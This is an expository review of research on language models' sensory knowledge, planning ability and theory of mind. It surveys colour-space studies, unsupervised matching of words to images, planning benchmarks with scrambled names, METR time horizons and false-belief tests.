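Text seems most likely to leave out what things look, sound and smell like. A dictionary can explain "red" only by mentioning things like blood and tomatoes, which helps readers who have seen them. But sensory knowledge includes several abilities: knowing that orange lies between red and yellow; judging, as most people would, that thunder is heard more than seen; pointing to the orange cup in a photograph; and experiencing the colour orange. A person blind from birth can have the first two abilities without the other two, so we can learn little about one of these abilities from evidence about another.

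### The arrangement of colours

Writers describe sunsets that turn from yellow to orange to red. They tell painters to mix red with yellow to make orange, and they call a shade "reddish orange" but hardly ever "reddish green". Together, these sentences place orange between red and yellow, though none of them conveys what orange looks like. Less explicitly, "crimson" and "scarlet" appear in similar sentences, so a language model ends up with similar lists of numbers for them.

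Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared such lists with CIELAB, a map of colours on which distances reflect how different two colours look to people. They checked whether colour words that were close together in the model were also close on the map, and they fitted a linear mapping from the lists to positions on the map. Both methods showed a clear correspondence, which was stronger for warm colours than for cool ones. Part of this difference seems to come from how people use the words, for example in set phrases.

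Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a few examples could tie the whole arrangement of colours to something outside ordinary language. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 a handful of colour names with their codes, three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light, and then asked for the names that matched other codes. Small models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 could name several colours that were not among the examples. Web pages are full of these codes, so some of the answers may have been in GPT-3's training data. This is less likely to explain the result of a similar test with directions, in which the model was shown examples of "left" in a small grid drawn in text and could then identify "right".

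The claim that text can't convey how colours relate to one another is "refuted".

The evidence for smell is thinner. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe a study of thousands of odorous chemicals and the words people use for them, such as "citrus" and "woody". People tended to use similar words for chemically similar molecules. A program given only the chemistry predicted the group of words with a score of 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People's descriptions of smells therefore contain some information about molecules, which a language model could in principle learn from. The study didn't test a language model, so it doesn't show that one has learned this.

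### Rating words as people do

Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate words on scales such as how strongly they experience the thing named by smelling it, or by moving a foot. Xu and colleagues (2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate 4,442 words in the same way. The models agreed with people most on scales that have little to do with the body, such as how emotionally arousing a word is, less on the sensory scales, and least on the motor ones, as LeCun or Harnad would have predicted. Models that had also trained on images did better on the scales related to vision.

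Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, used a more open-ended test, asking 21 models to list four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might list a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. They sorted the answers into four kinds: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and verbal associations. They then measured whether the models gave each kind of answer for the same nouns as people did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the best model averaged about 0.38. Two groups of people compared with each other would score about 0.97. The models gave far more verbal associations than people and mentioned feelings much less often, and larger models did no better than small ones.

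The same 21 models also rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, sound, and taste or smell. The best model reached about 0.76, compared with about 0.87 for people. Larger models did better on this test, which suggests that more text and computing can help. On the 93 nouns that appeared in both tests, the models reached 78% of the human level when they rated the words and 32% when they listed properties. They had therefore learned many of people's associations that they left out of their lists. Post-training seems to be partly responsible, because models without it listed properties in a somewhat more human way. A model that lists "law" and "court" for "justice" may be answering in the style of a reference book.

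Models were still weak at sensory ratings. Chlapanis and colleagues searched two small Gemma 3 models, whose sensory ratings were far below the human level, for internal features that rose and fell with people's ratings. They found some for every sense, and a few tracked people's ratings better than the model's own answers did. This suggests the models contain more sensory information than their answers show, although picking the best match from a large pool makes the match look stronger than it is.

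The claim that language models can't rate sensory and motor words as people do is classed as "standing". It is less clear that learning from text explains this failure, since both Gemma models can also process images.

### Text and photographs with nothing to link them

Bender and Koller's photograph test is more demanding because a system has to connect words to actual images. In the thought experiment, engineers train a system on English text and a huge collection of photographs, without indicating which words go with which photographs. They then show it a picture and ask how many of the dogs in it are jumping. As with the Java test, Bender and Koller's point was that the demand is absurd.

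In *Unsupervised Vision-and-Language Pre-training Without Parallel Images and Captions* (2020), an early attempt that bypassed the conditions, Li, You and colleagues trained a model on separate text and images. On four standard tests, it performed nearly as well as a model trained on captioned pictures. But they linked the two collections with a program that recognises and names objects. That program had already learned which words go with which objects, so the model still relied indirectly on paired words and images.

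To meet the conditions, a system has to rely on the arrangement of words resembling the arrangement of pictures. Søgaard's comparison of text-only and image-only models suggested that the two arrangements are alike, and a prompt can make them more alike. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to text-only Qwen3 models and told them to imagine seeing what each caption described. They then checked whether captions that were close together in a model's internal numbers matched pictures that were close together in those of DINOv2, an image model. Telling the models to "see" increased the overlap with DINOv2, and telling them to "hear" increased the overlap with a model trained on sounds.

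Given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" without the instruction, Qwen3 wrote about Thailand, and the caption's neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the instruction, it wrote about fried rice, omelette and shrimp, and the neighbours were other dishes. Adding random visual words to the captions reduced the overlap, so the details had to be appropriate. The practical benefit was small: when a Qwen3 model answered yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone, the instruction raised its score from 64.8 to 67.1.

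### Matching by shape alone

If the two arrangements are similar enough, a program can match words to pictures without a single labelled example. Suppose a language model puts "cat" and "dog" 2 units apart, "cat" and "aeroplane" 9 apart, and "dog" and "aeroplane" 8 apart. An image model has sorted its photographs into three unnamed piles. Piles A and B are 8 apart, A and C are 3 apart, and B and C are 9 apart. The program tries every way of giving the words to the piles and adds up the squared differences between the distances:

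D(π) = Σ (Xᵢⱼ − Y_π(i)π(j))²

Here Xᵢⱼ is the distance between piles i and j, π is a way of assigning words to piles, Y holds the distances between words, and the sum runs over all pairs of piles. Calling C "cat", A "dog" and B "aeroplane" gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. Swapping "cat" and "dog" gives 3. If the program instead calls B "cat", A "dog" and C "aeroplane", the total is 61. (The numbers are invented.)

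The example also shows why this method is better at broad categories than at details. A little noise in the distances could make the program confuse cats with dogs, but it would take a lot to make it confuse cats with aeroplanes. The arrangement also has to be asymmetrical. If colours formed a symmetrical wheel, a program could turn the wheel and every distance would still match, so it could never tell which colour was red. Real colours are less symmetrical. For example, a strong yellow is always light, while a strong blue is dark.

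Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, used this approach on sets of ten categories, where a computer can check all 3,628,800 possible assignments. Using DINOv2, they matched 80% of the categories correctly on one set and 100% on another. The photographs in that experiment were already sorted by category. When the program had to sort them too, the best combination of models labelled 51% of the photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy fell with more categories.

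Later methods match individual photographs and captions. The method in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) first matches rough clusters in the two collections. It then finds the rotation that best lines up the matched items, uses it to improve the matches, and repeats these two steps. *From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) made this more reliable by pooling seven image models and three text models before searching for matches. The table gives the average number of wrong captions, out of 1,000, that each method ranks above the right one for a photograph.

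| Method | Photographs paired with captions | Wrong captions ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | none | 500 |
| Schnaus and colleagues (2026) | none | 154 |
| Yin and colleagues | none | 10 |
| Rotation fitted on true pairs | 41,391 | 4 |
| CLIP, trained on captioned images | 400 million | fewer than 1 |

Ten in 1,000 is less impressive when the program has to name what is in a picture. With 1,000 categories to choose from, the pooled method was right 12.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing and 19.3% for the rotation fitted on true pairs. On medical scans and molecules, the pooled method did no better than chance, though fitting a rotation on true pairs worked much better. In those cases the wrong matches fitted the distances better than the right ones, so a more thorough search would not have helped.

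The photographs and captions usually came from the same dataset, so the program might have been recovering hidden pairs. Schnaus and colleagues tested this in 2026 by matching photographs from one dataset with captions from another. The error rose from 154 to 236 in 1,000, which was still far better than guessing. A more serious objection is that all the captions were written to describe pictures. Bender and Koller imagined ordinary English text, most of which describes nothing visible, and Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that such text would probably be harder to match.

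Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove that, under idealised conditions, separate systems for text and images will learn the same arrangement up to a rotation. The main condition is that each system trains on pairs of observations of the same scene, such as two descriptions of one photograph. Next-word prediction doesn't meet this condition, and they call it "a remarkably inefficient route" to a shared arrangement. The best language model they tested, with 72 billion weights, shared about 1.5 of each item's ten nearest neighbours with DINOv2, where chance would give about 0.1. Their own text model, with only 109 million weights, shared about 1.8.

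They also matched their text model to images without using paired texts and images. With 100 categories, the right category was among the top five guesses 64% of the time, compared with at most 56% for the language models in the earlier study. But this text model had help that Bender and Koller ruled out. Its training texts were grouped by image, and another model had generated most of them from the images. The result is good evidence that text can hold a lot of visual structure, but weaker evidence about what a system could learn from unsorted text.

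The cleanest result for the photograph test comes from a Qwen3 model trained only on text and DINOv2, which was trained only on images. Schnaus and colleagues reported in 2026 that when the two were matched without any examples of which words go with which pictures, they put 79.6% of photographs into the right one of ten categories. The claim that a system can't connect words to pictures without such examples is therefore "refuted" for broad categories. These matching programs recover the kind of scene but often miss details, such as how many dogs are jumping. Models trained on captioned pictures can answer questions about such details, though Xie and Alanwar note that they often answer without using the picture. The verdict for detailed questions about a photograph is therefore "overtaken".

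### Having the sensation

The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Many people feel that she learns something when she first sees a ripe tomato. But before then she would have passed any written exam on colour, and once she had learned which measurements go with "red", she could have sorted tomatoes with an instrument. The claim that language models lack the sensation of red may likewise be true, but no observable failure would follow from it, so the verdict is "untestable".

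## Planning

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. It is easier to test than sensory knowledge, because a simple program can check whether a plan works.

Suppose a truck and a package are in Paris, and the package has to reach London. Three actions are available. "Load" puts the package in the truck if both are in the same city. "Drive" takes the truck to the other city. "Unload" takes the package out of the truck, wherever the truck is. If each action happens once, there are six possible orders, and only "load, drive, unload" works. A plan that starts with "drive" fails because the truck leaves without the package. "Load, unload, drive" can be carried out but leaves the package in Paris. Trying every order is easy here, but with ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of twenty steps.

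People who say that a machine can or can't plan may mean different things. A plan is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the goal is true at the end. Finding the shortest valid plan is harder, because the planner has to rule out every shorter one. For example, a delivery plan that starts by driving an empty truck to London and back can be valid, but it isn't the shortest. Some planning programs are also guaranteed never to return an invalid plan and to find a valid one eventually if one exists. People may also mean carrying out a long task, which lets the machine change its plan along the way, for example when a road is closed, but also requires it to perform each step, such as driving.

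### Retrieval or a missing world model

The best-known sceptics about planning are Subbarao Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam and their colleagues at Arizona State University. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), they argued that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". They thought a model asked for a plan pieces one together from similar plans in its training data, without working out what each action would do. Kambhampati called this "universal approximate retrieval" in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024).

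One reason Kambhampati and colleagues give is that a language model uses the same amount of computing for every token. Some yes-or-no questions in logic are extremely hard, but a model can answer "yes" to one of them as quickly as to an easy question, so, they argue, it can't have worked out the answer. This is a good argument about a model that answers immediately, but it is much weaker against one that writes out its working, because that model can use more tokens on harder problems. They anticipated this reply and said that step-by-step prompts or training change the nature of the task. That may be so, but a forecaster wants to know what the model can do with the working included.

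In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun said that language models "certainly can't plan". He argues that planning needs a world model, which predicts what will happen if a system takes a given action in the present situation. The system can then try out sequences of actions in this model and pick the one that ends closest to the goal, as engineers have done for rockets since the 1960s. He thinks a system most probably can't learn such a model by predicting words, because text contains too little information.

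LeCun's usual example of planning is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. The traveller has to get to the airport, which means hailing a taxi, which means leaving the building, and so on down to the muscles that lift a person out of a chair. LeCun accepted that a language model could supply the upper levels of this plan if it had trained on similar ones. But he said it would have to "regurgitate the template" and couldn't plan for situations it had never encountered.

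LeCun's argument is about missing contact with the world, while Kambhampati's is about how language models compute and would apply equally to a model with cameras and a body. They also disagree about what text provides. Planning requires knowing what the available actions do and assembling them so that no step spoils another. Kambhampati thinks language models have learned a lot about actions from text but can't assemble them into a plan, whereas LeCun thinks they lack the knowledge of how actions change the world.

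The standard tests state the rules in the prompt, so a classical planner, a program that searches systematically through possible actions, can solve them without any sensory experience of the objects involved. If a language model fails these tests, that supports Kambhampati's claim but provides little evidence about whether the model needed to perceive or act in the physical world.

### Blocks with meaningless names

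*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a set of planning problems for language models. The most widely used part has 600 problems in Blocksworld, an old test in which a hand rearranges three to five coloured blocks. The hand can hold only one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top of it.

In one problem, a yellow block sits on an orange one and a red block sits on a blue one. The goal is to put the orange block on the red one. GPT-4 moved the yellow block and then the red block to the table, and put the orange block on the red one. The plan was valid, but moving the red block was unnecessary, so GPT-4 took six actions when four were enough.

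A model might solve these problems because its training text contains a lot about stacking things. PlanBench therefore includes versions that replace the names of actions and properties with either misleading words or random strings. In the delivery example, "load" might become "forgive" in one version and "x7q" in the other. The prompt still gives all the rules, and the change makes no difference to a classical planner. But a system that works by retrieving familiar plans can no longer use the original words to find them.

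These are the numbers of Blocksworld problems, out of 600, that four OpenAI models solved. The prompts included one worked example for the three earlier models and none for o1-preview, from 2024.

| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |

The first three rows come from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023). They also gave Blocksworld problems to people, who did much better than the models. After further training on solved problems, GPT-3 still got only 122 of the 600 right.

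A lower score with scrambled names doesn't by itself prove that a model was retrieving plans, because people would probably also make more mistakes if they had to remember that "x7q" means "load". But GPT-4's score fell almost to zero, and it got only about 10% right even when the prompt explained how to translate the misleading words back into ordinary ones. That is strong evidence that GPT-4 depended heavily on familiar wording.

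### The first reasoning models

The table's last row comes from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), in which Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview within a week of its release. OpenAI had trained the model to write a long passage of private working before it answers, and the researchers guessed that this involved reinforcement learning. o1-preview solved 53% of the problems with misleading words, while no earlier model in their comparison had solved even 5%. The researchers made up the random strings for this test, so o1-preview couldn't have seen them in training.

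o1-preview was much less reliable on larger problems, solving about 24% of 110 Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps. Given 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and produced a full plan, necessarily a wrong one, for 54.

The following month, a longer study, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), added delivery problems with trucks and planes. o1-preview solved 94% of these with ordinary names and 52% with scrambled ones. Valmeekam and colleagues called it an "approximate reasoner" and treated it as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model", to which their earlier claims about language models didn't apply. It's reasonable to distinguish the two kinds of training, but o1-preview still writes one token after another, and anyone who had relied on "language models can't plan" to predict what OpenAI's next product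 would do would have been wrong.

### 360 new problems

The problems in PlanBench are small and have been public for years. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and have since tested newer models. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. The domains include stacking blocks, running a lift, pushing boxes around a warehouse and making sandwiches for children with allergies. Blocksworld problems could have up to 477 blocks, and some problems had known plans of more than 1,000 steps.

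Each language model got the rules, the problem, solved examples from two other domains and a short list of common mistakes to avoid. It had one attempt and no tools. A checking program then went through every plan, and a single impossible step made the whole plan count as a failure. For comparison, three classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. These are the numbers solved, out of 360:

| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
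|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a section of the 2023 competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems than Scorpion Maidu, but this lead could be luck because it had only one attempt at each problem, so it is safer to call them level. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners, and Scorpion Maidu solved 30. On the problems about planetary rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

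Several of the language models' plans had more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729. If a model got each step right 99% of the time and corrected no mistakes, only about 13% of its 200-step plans would be valid. So the models that produced these plans must make very few mistakes or correct most of them before they answer.

The scrambled problems are the best evidence against the retrieval theory, because Kambhampati himself proposed scrambling to tell retrieval from planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when the names were scrambled. The other models had larger drops, so most of them still get considerable help from meaningful names.

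Corrêa and colleagues also found a weakness in this evidence. Gemini's written working shows that it often recognised a domain despite the random strings. For example, it could tell from the rules about pushing things around a grid that a problem was really Sokoban, a well-known puzzle game. It consistently recognised four of the eight domains, and for those it may have drawn on solutions it had read. But its score fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it never recognised. If its performance had depended on recognition, the score should have fallen more in the second group.

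The claim that language models can't find valid plans by themselves is "refuted". Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 trained on images as well as text, but DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model, solved 93 of the scrambled problems. LeCun's claim that language models can't plan for unfamiliar situations is also "refuted", at least for situations that people can describe in words. These results don't test his point about muscles, which concerns movements that words can't specify.

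Kambhampati wrote that if further training on planning problems improved a model's guesses, this would only turn planning into retrieval and wouldn't show that the model could plan. On that reading, the verdict on the retrieval theory is "untestable", because no score could refute it.

LeCun (2023) made a more limited claim that has held up better. He wrote on X that making language models bigger and training them on more data would not fix their poor planning. GPT-4.1 solved none of the scrambled problems, and Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's big improvement probably came from its training in reasoning. So LeCun may have been right that size and data were not enough, but the models seem to have lacked practice at solving problems, which they can get entirely in text.

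### Shortest plans, guarantees and cost

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and rebuilt the stacks from scratch, which works but wastes moves. The researchers report that classical planners are still decisively better at finding the shortest plan. The claim that language models can't reliably find the shortest plan is "standing".

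Language models also can't guarantee that their answers are correct. For problems with formal rules, a checking program can catch invalid plans, as it did in this test, but it can't show that a problem has no solution. Valmeekam and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants to certify that no sequence of steps would let an attacker into a network. A model could fail to find an attack even if one exists.

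Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, looked at this kind of weakness in small open models with up to 27 billion weights. They used 1,040 questions of eight types. Some ask what an action would do next. Others ask whether a situation can ever be reached, or what must become true at some point in every valid plan. (In the delivery example, the package has to be in the truck at some point.)

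A statistical model with two separate abilities fitted the answers best. It treats the chance of a correct answer as a product:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the language model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much of each the question demands, and σ turns any number into a probability. If the two factors are 0.9 and 0.2, the chance of success is their product, 0.18, so being good at one ability doesn't make up for being bad at the other. Larger models and longer working improved the first ability, which is mostly about following individual steps, but did little for the second, which is mostly about what can and can't be reached. The leading models are far larger, so it isn't clear that they share this weakness.

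Sceptics also object to the cost. Valmeekam and colleagues paid about $42 for every 100 problems they gave o1-preview. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all of them on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each, at almost no cost. The gap was still large in Corrêa and colleagues' study, where the classical planners ran on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and DeepSeek-R1 needed more than 1,000 gigabytes. This matters a great deal to a delivery company with thousands of routes to plan, but less to someone who needs only one plan and is willing to pay for it.

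Engineers can also combine language models with classical planners, as Kambhampati has long recommended. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues had language models translate written problems into formal rules and pass them to a classical planner. This raised GPT-5.4's score from 33% to 100% on Blocksworld with misleading words, and from 7% to 100% on scrambled delivery problems.

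GPT-5.4's scores without help look surprisingly low. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model from Google, got about 97% on the same problems unaided, and the smaller GPT-5 mini averaged 77% across four sets of problems where GPT-5.4 averaged 28%. GPT-5 mini is unlikely to be the better planner. A more likely explanation is the settings, such as how much working each model did before it answered. Someone who tested only GPT-5.4 this way could easily have concluded that language models still can't plan.

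### Carrying out long tasks

A written plan has to be right before anyone acts on it. A model working as an agent can run a program, read the error message and try something else, so it may finish a long job without ever having a complete plan. But it has to carry out the steps as well as order them.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this with a "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as how long people with the relevant expertise typically take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models are rapidly getting better at the kinds of task involved in AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot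 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original results. METR added much longer tasks for the update and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

The trend is more certain than the exact figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If the measured horizon is ten hours, the true one could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

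AI seems to perform much worse on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Work inside a company often has unclear goals, and it isn't set up for a program to grade.

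METR also gave models some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that in one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Designing tests is also a kind of planning, but the goal is hard to specify, so reinforcement learning has no clear success to reward.

LeCun could accept all of METR's software results. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* quotes him in a more recent interview as saying that language models work well for coding and mathematics, where "the mere manipulation of symbols" is the basis of reasoning. For everyday tasks that need common sense and planning, he says, they are "never going to get there". (Gamble's firm has invested in LeCun's company, which is building an alternative.) His exception for symbolic tasks would also cover Blocksworld and the delivery problems, which are symbols and rules once somebody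 has written them down. His remaining claim is about planning in situations nobody has described in advance, such as a kitchen where the tap turns out to be broken. LeCun doesn't name an everyday task that a language model will fail to plan, so the verdict on this claim is "untestable" for now.

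## Reasoning about other people's beliefs

Psychologists call the ability to track what others know, want and believe "theory of mind". Since the 1980s they have tested it in children with versions of this false-belief story: Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back? Young children tend to say the box, because the marble is there. Most begin to give the right answer, the basket, between the ages of four and six. To do so, they have to distinguish where the marble is from where Sally thinks it is.

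Someone who says that language models lack theory of mind could mean at least four things. A model might be unable to answer questions about what a character in a story believes. It might answer them but go wrong when somebody changes a detail. It might lose track of who knows what in a live conversation. Or it might say correctly what Sally believes but fail to act on it, for example by not telling her that the marble is in the box when she needs it. Most of the research is about the first two, but the last two matter most to anyone worried about manipulation, since a fraudster has to follow what the victim believes and act on it.

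### Is language enough?

*Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 on computer-generated stories about people who enter and leave rooms and move objects. GPT-3 was right 90–100% of the time when asked where an object really was or where it had been at the start. When asked where a character would look for the object, or where one character thought another would look, it was right at most 60% of the time, and guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%. GPT-3 could evidently keep track of the events, but not of which ones each character had missed.

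GPT-3 also got only 55% of three-choice questions about everyday social situations right, more than 30 points below people. One question says that Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children for the summer, and asks what Tracy will want to do next. GPT-3 answered that Tracy would save up for a vacation, which is what Aubrey might do.

The largest version of GPT-3 was only slightly better than the smaller ones, and Sap and colleagues concluded that scale alone was "likely not the most effective way" to produce social understanding. They suspected that the kinds of text in the training data were part of the problem and discussed letting models learn through interaction. Their claim is only about the most effective way, so it could still be true even if a larger text-trained model succeeded. The verdict is therefore "untestable".

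Psychologists also care whether text is enough, because according to one theory, children develop theory of mind partly by hearing people talk about what others think. Sean Trott and colleagues tested this theory on GPT-3 in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), since a language model has been exposed to far more language than any child. They left out models trained on human ratings because those had arguably learned from more than the statistics of language.

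Researchers wrote twelve new stories, with sixteen versions of each. In one story, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. David sees the move in half of the versions, and in the others he has gone out for snacks. The story ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the reader must supply the next word. People completed the sentences correctly about 83% of the time and GPT-3 about 75%. The researchers concluded that exposure to language may explain part of the human ability, but that other mechanisms must contribute.

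The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow from one model's score, since GPT-3 may simply have been a poor learner. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, dealt with part of this problem by giving the same stories to 41 open models from five families. For each story they compared the probabilities of the two places:

log odds = log P(garage) − log P(fridge)

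A positive number means that the model favours the garage. In 14 of the 41 models, this number depended reliably on whether David had seen the move, always in the right direction. The best model was right 74.5% of the time, and the average was 56.4%. A tenfold increase in the number of weights added about eight points to accuracy. But several larger models tested separately, with up to 72 billion weights, did no better than the best of the 41.

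The models matched people in one respect. "David thinks the wine is in the" suggests more strongly that David is wrong than "David looks for the wine in the" does, perhaps because people often say "thinks" about beliefs they doubt. After "thinks", both people and models leaned towards the wine's old location, and the size of the effect in people was close to the average across the models. The models had apparently learned this habit of wording fully, but had learned less about what a person misses by leaving the room.

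The claim that exposure to language doesn't fully explain human performance is "standing", but it concerns where a human ability comes from and is a poor guide to what current AI systems can do. All five model families date from 2024 or earlier, and the models had to complete each sentence immediately, without working through intermediate steps. Trott and colleagues also excluded the leading closed models because their developers disclose too little about how the models were trained.

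### Popcorn in a transparent bag

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could answer questions about classic false-belief stories about as well as a nine-year-old. He argued that either language models had theory of mind, or the tests psychologists had long used on children didn't measure it. He took the first view.

In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag that she can't see into. It is full of popcorn, but the label says "chocolate", and Sam reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 99% to Sam's believing that the bag was full of chocolate, which is right. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied the same month with altered stories. Here is one of them in full, slightly reworded:

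A transparent plastic bag is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, finds it and reads the label.

Sam can see the popcorn, so the label shouldn't fool her. GPT-3.5 still gave chocolate 95% and popcorn 0%.

This is a perturbation test, which makes small changes to a familiar problem to check whether success depended on having seen the original. Scrambling the names in planning tests serves the same purpose. False-belief stories are common in training data, and a model could learn from them that the character always believes the label. That template gives the right answer to Kosinski's story and the wrong one to Ullman's, although the two stories share most of their words. A model that infers what Sam can see would get both right.

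GPT-3.5 also predicted that Sam would believe the bag held chocolate when she couldn't read (98%), when a friend she trusted had told her it held popcorn (97%), and when she had filled the bag and written the false label herself (87%). The ability was also unreliable, because its answers changed with small differences in the prompt. When the transparent-bag story continued with "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating", GPT-3.5 rated popcorn more likely than chocolate, by 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported chocolate here too, and he traced the difference to an accidental extra space in his prompt.

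Ullman thinks a telling failure should outweigh many successes. If a machine gets a hundred problems like 5 × 5 right and then fails completely at 213 × 261, nobody should say it has mastered 99% of multiplication, because it evidently hasn't learned the method. That is a fair point about how GPT-3.5 was getting its answers, but a weaker reason to expect the failure to last. Later models, for example, went on to multiply much longer numbers.

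The failures may also have had less to do with beliefs than they seemed to. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story one step at a time and found that models often missed the commonsense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. According to Keller and Eisenmann, many of the errors disappeared when the story stated such implications explicitly. This explanation fits the bag story but not the trusted-friend story, which states outright that Sam believes the friend.

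### New stories and adversarial ones

Researchers then wrote stories that models couldn't have been trained on. For a 2024 study, Kosinski had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as a six-year-old. The same year, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on a wide range of theory-of-mind tests. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony and other non-literal language. But those tests came from earlier publications, which were probably in GPT-4's training data. On another collection of tests, which were written from scratch, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people.

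Melanie Sclar and colleagues set a much harder test in 2025. Their program, ExploreToM, builds stories out of simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or sending a message, and records what each character knows after every step. In one story, Anne and Beth are in the kitchen when Beth salts an apple. Beth leaves and texts Charles about it, and then Charles comes in. The program can use its record to check answers to questions such as whether Anne knows that the apple is salted (she does). It also searches for the stories that are hardest for models. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that accuracy on those stories fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama 3.1 70B.

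The search deliberately looked for difficult stories, so GPT-4o would get more than 9% of ordinary ones right. But the result shows that GPT-4o had no reliable way to keep track of who knew what.

Newer models do much better on stories of this kind, at least when the stories aren't chosen for difficulty. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) adapted ExploreToM but left out its search for hard stories. They counted a story as passed only if the model answered every question about it correctly. On 440 stories involving false beliefs, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed between 77% and 84%. Two older models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, passed 10% or fewer of the same stories, so easier stories can't explain all of the improvement. Slater and colleagues suggest searching for the stories that newer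 models find hardest, which would allow a fairer comparison with GPT-4o's 9%.

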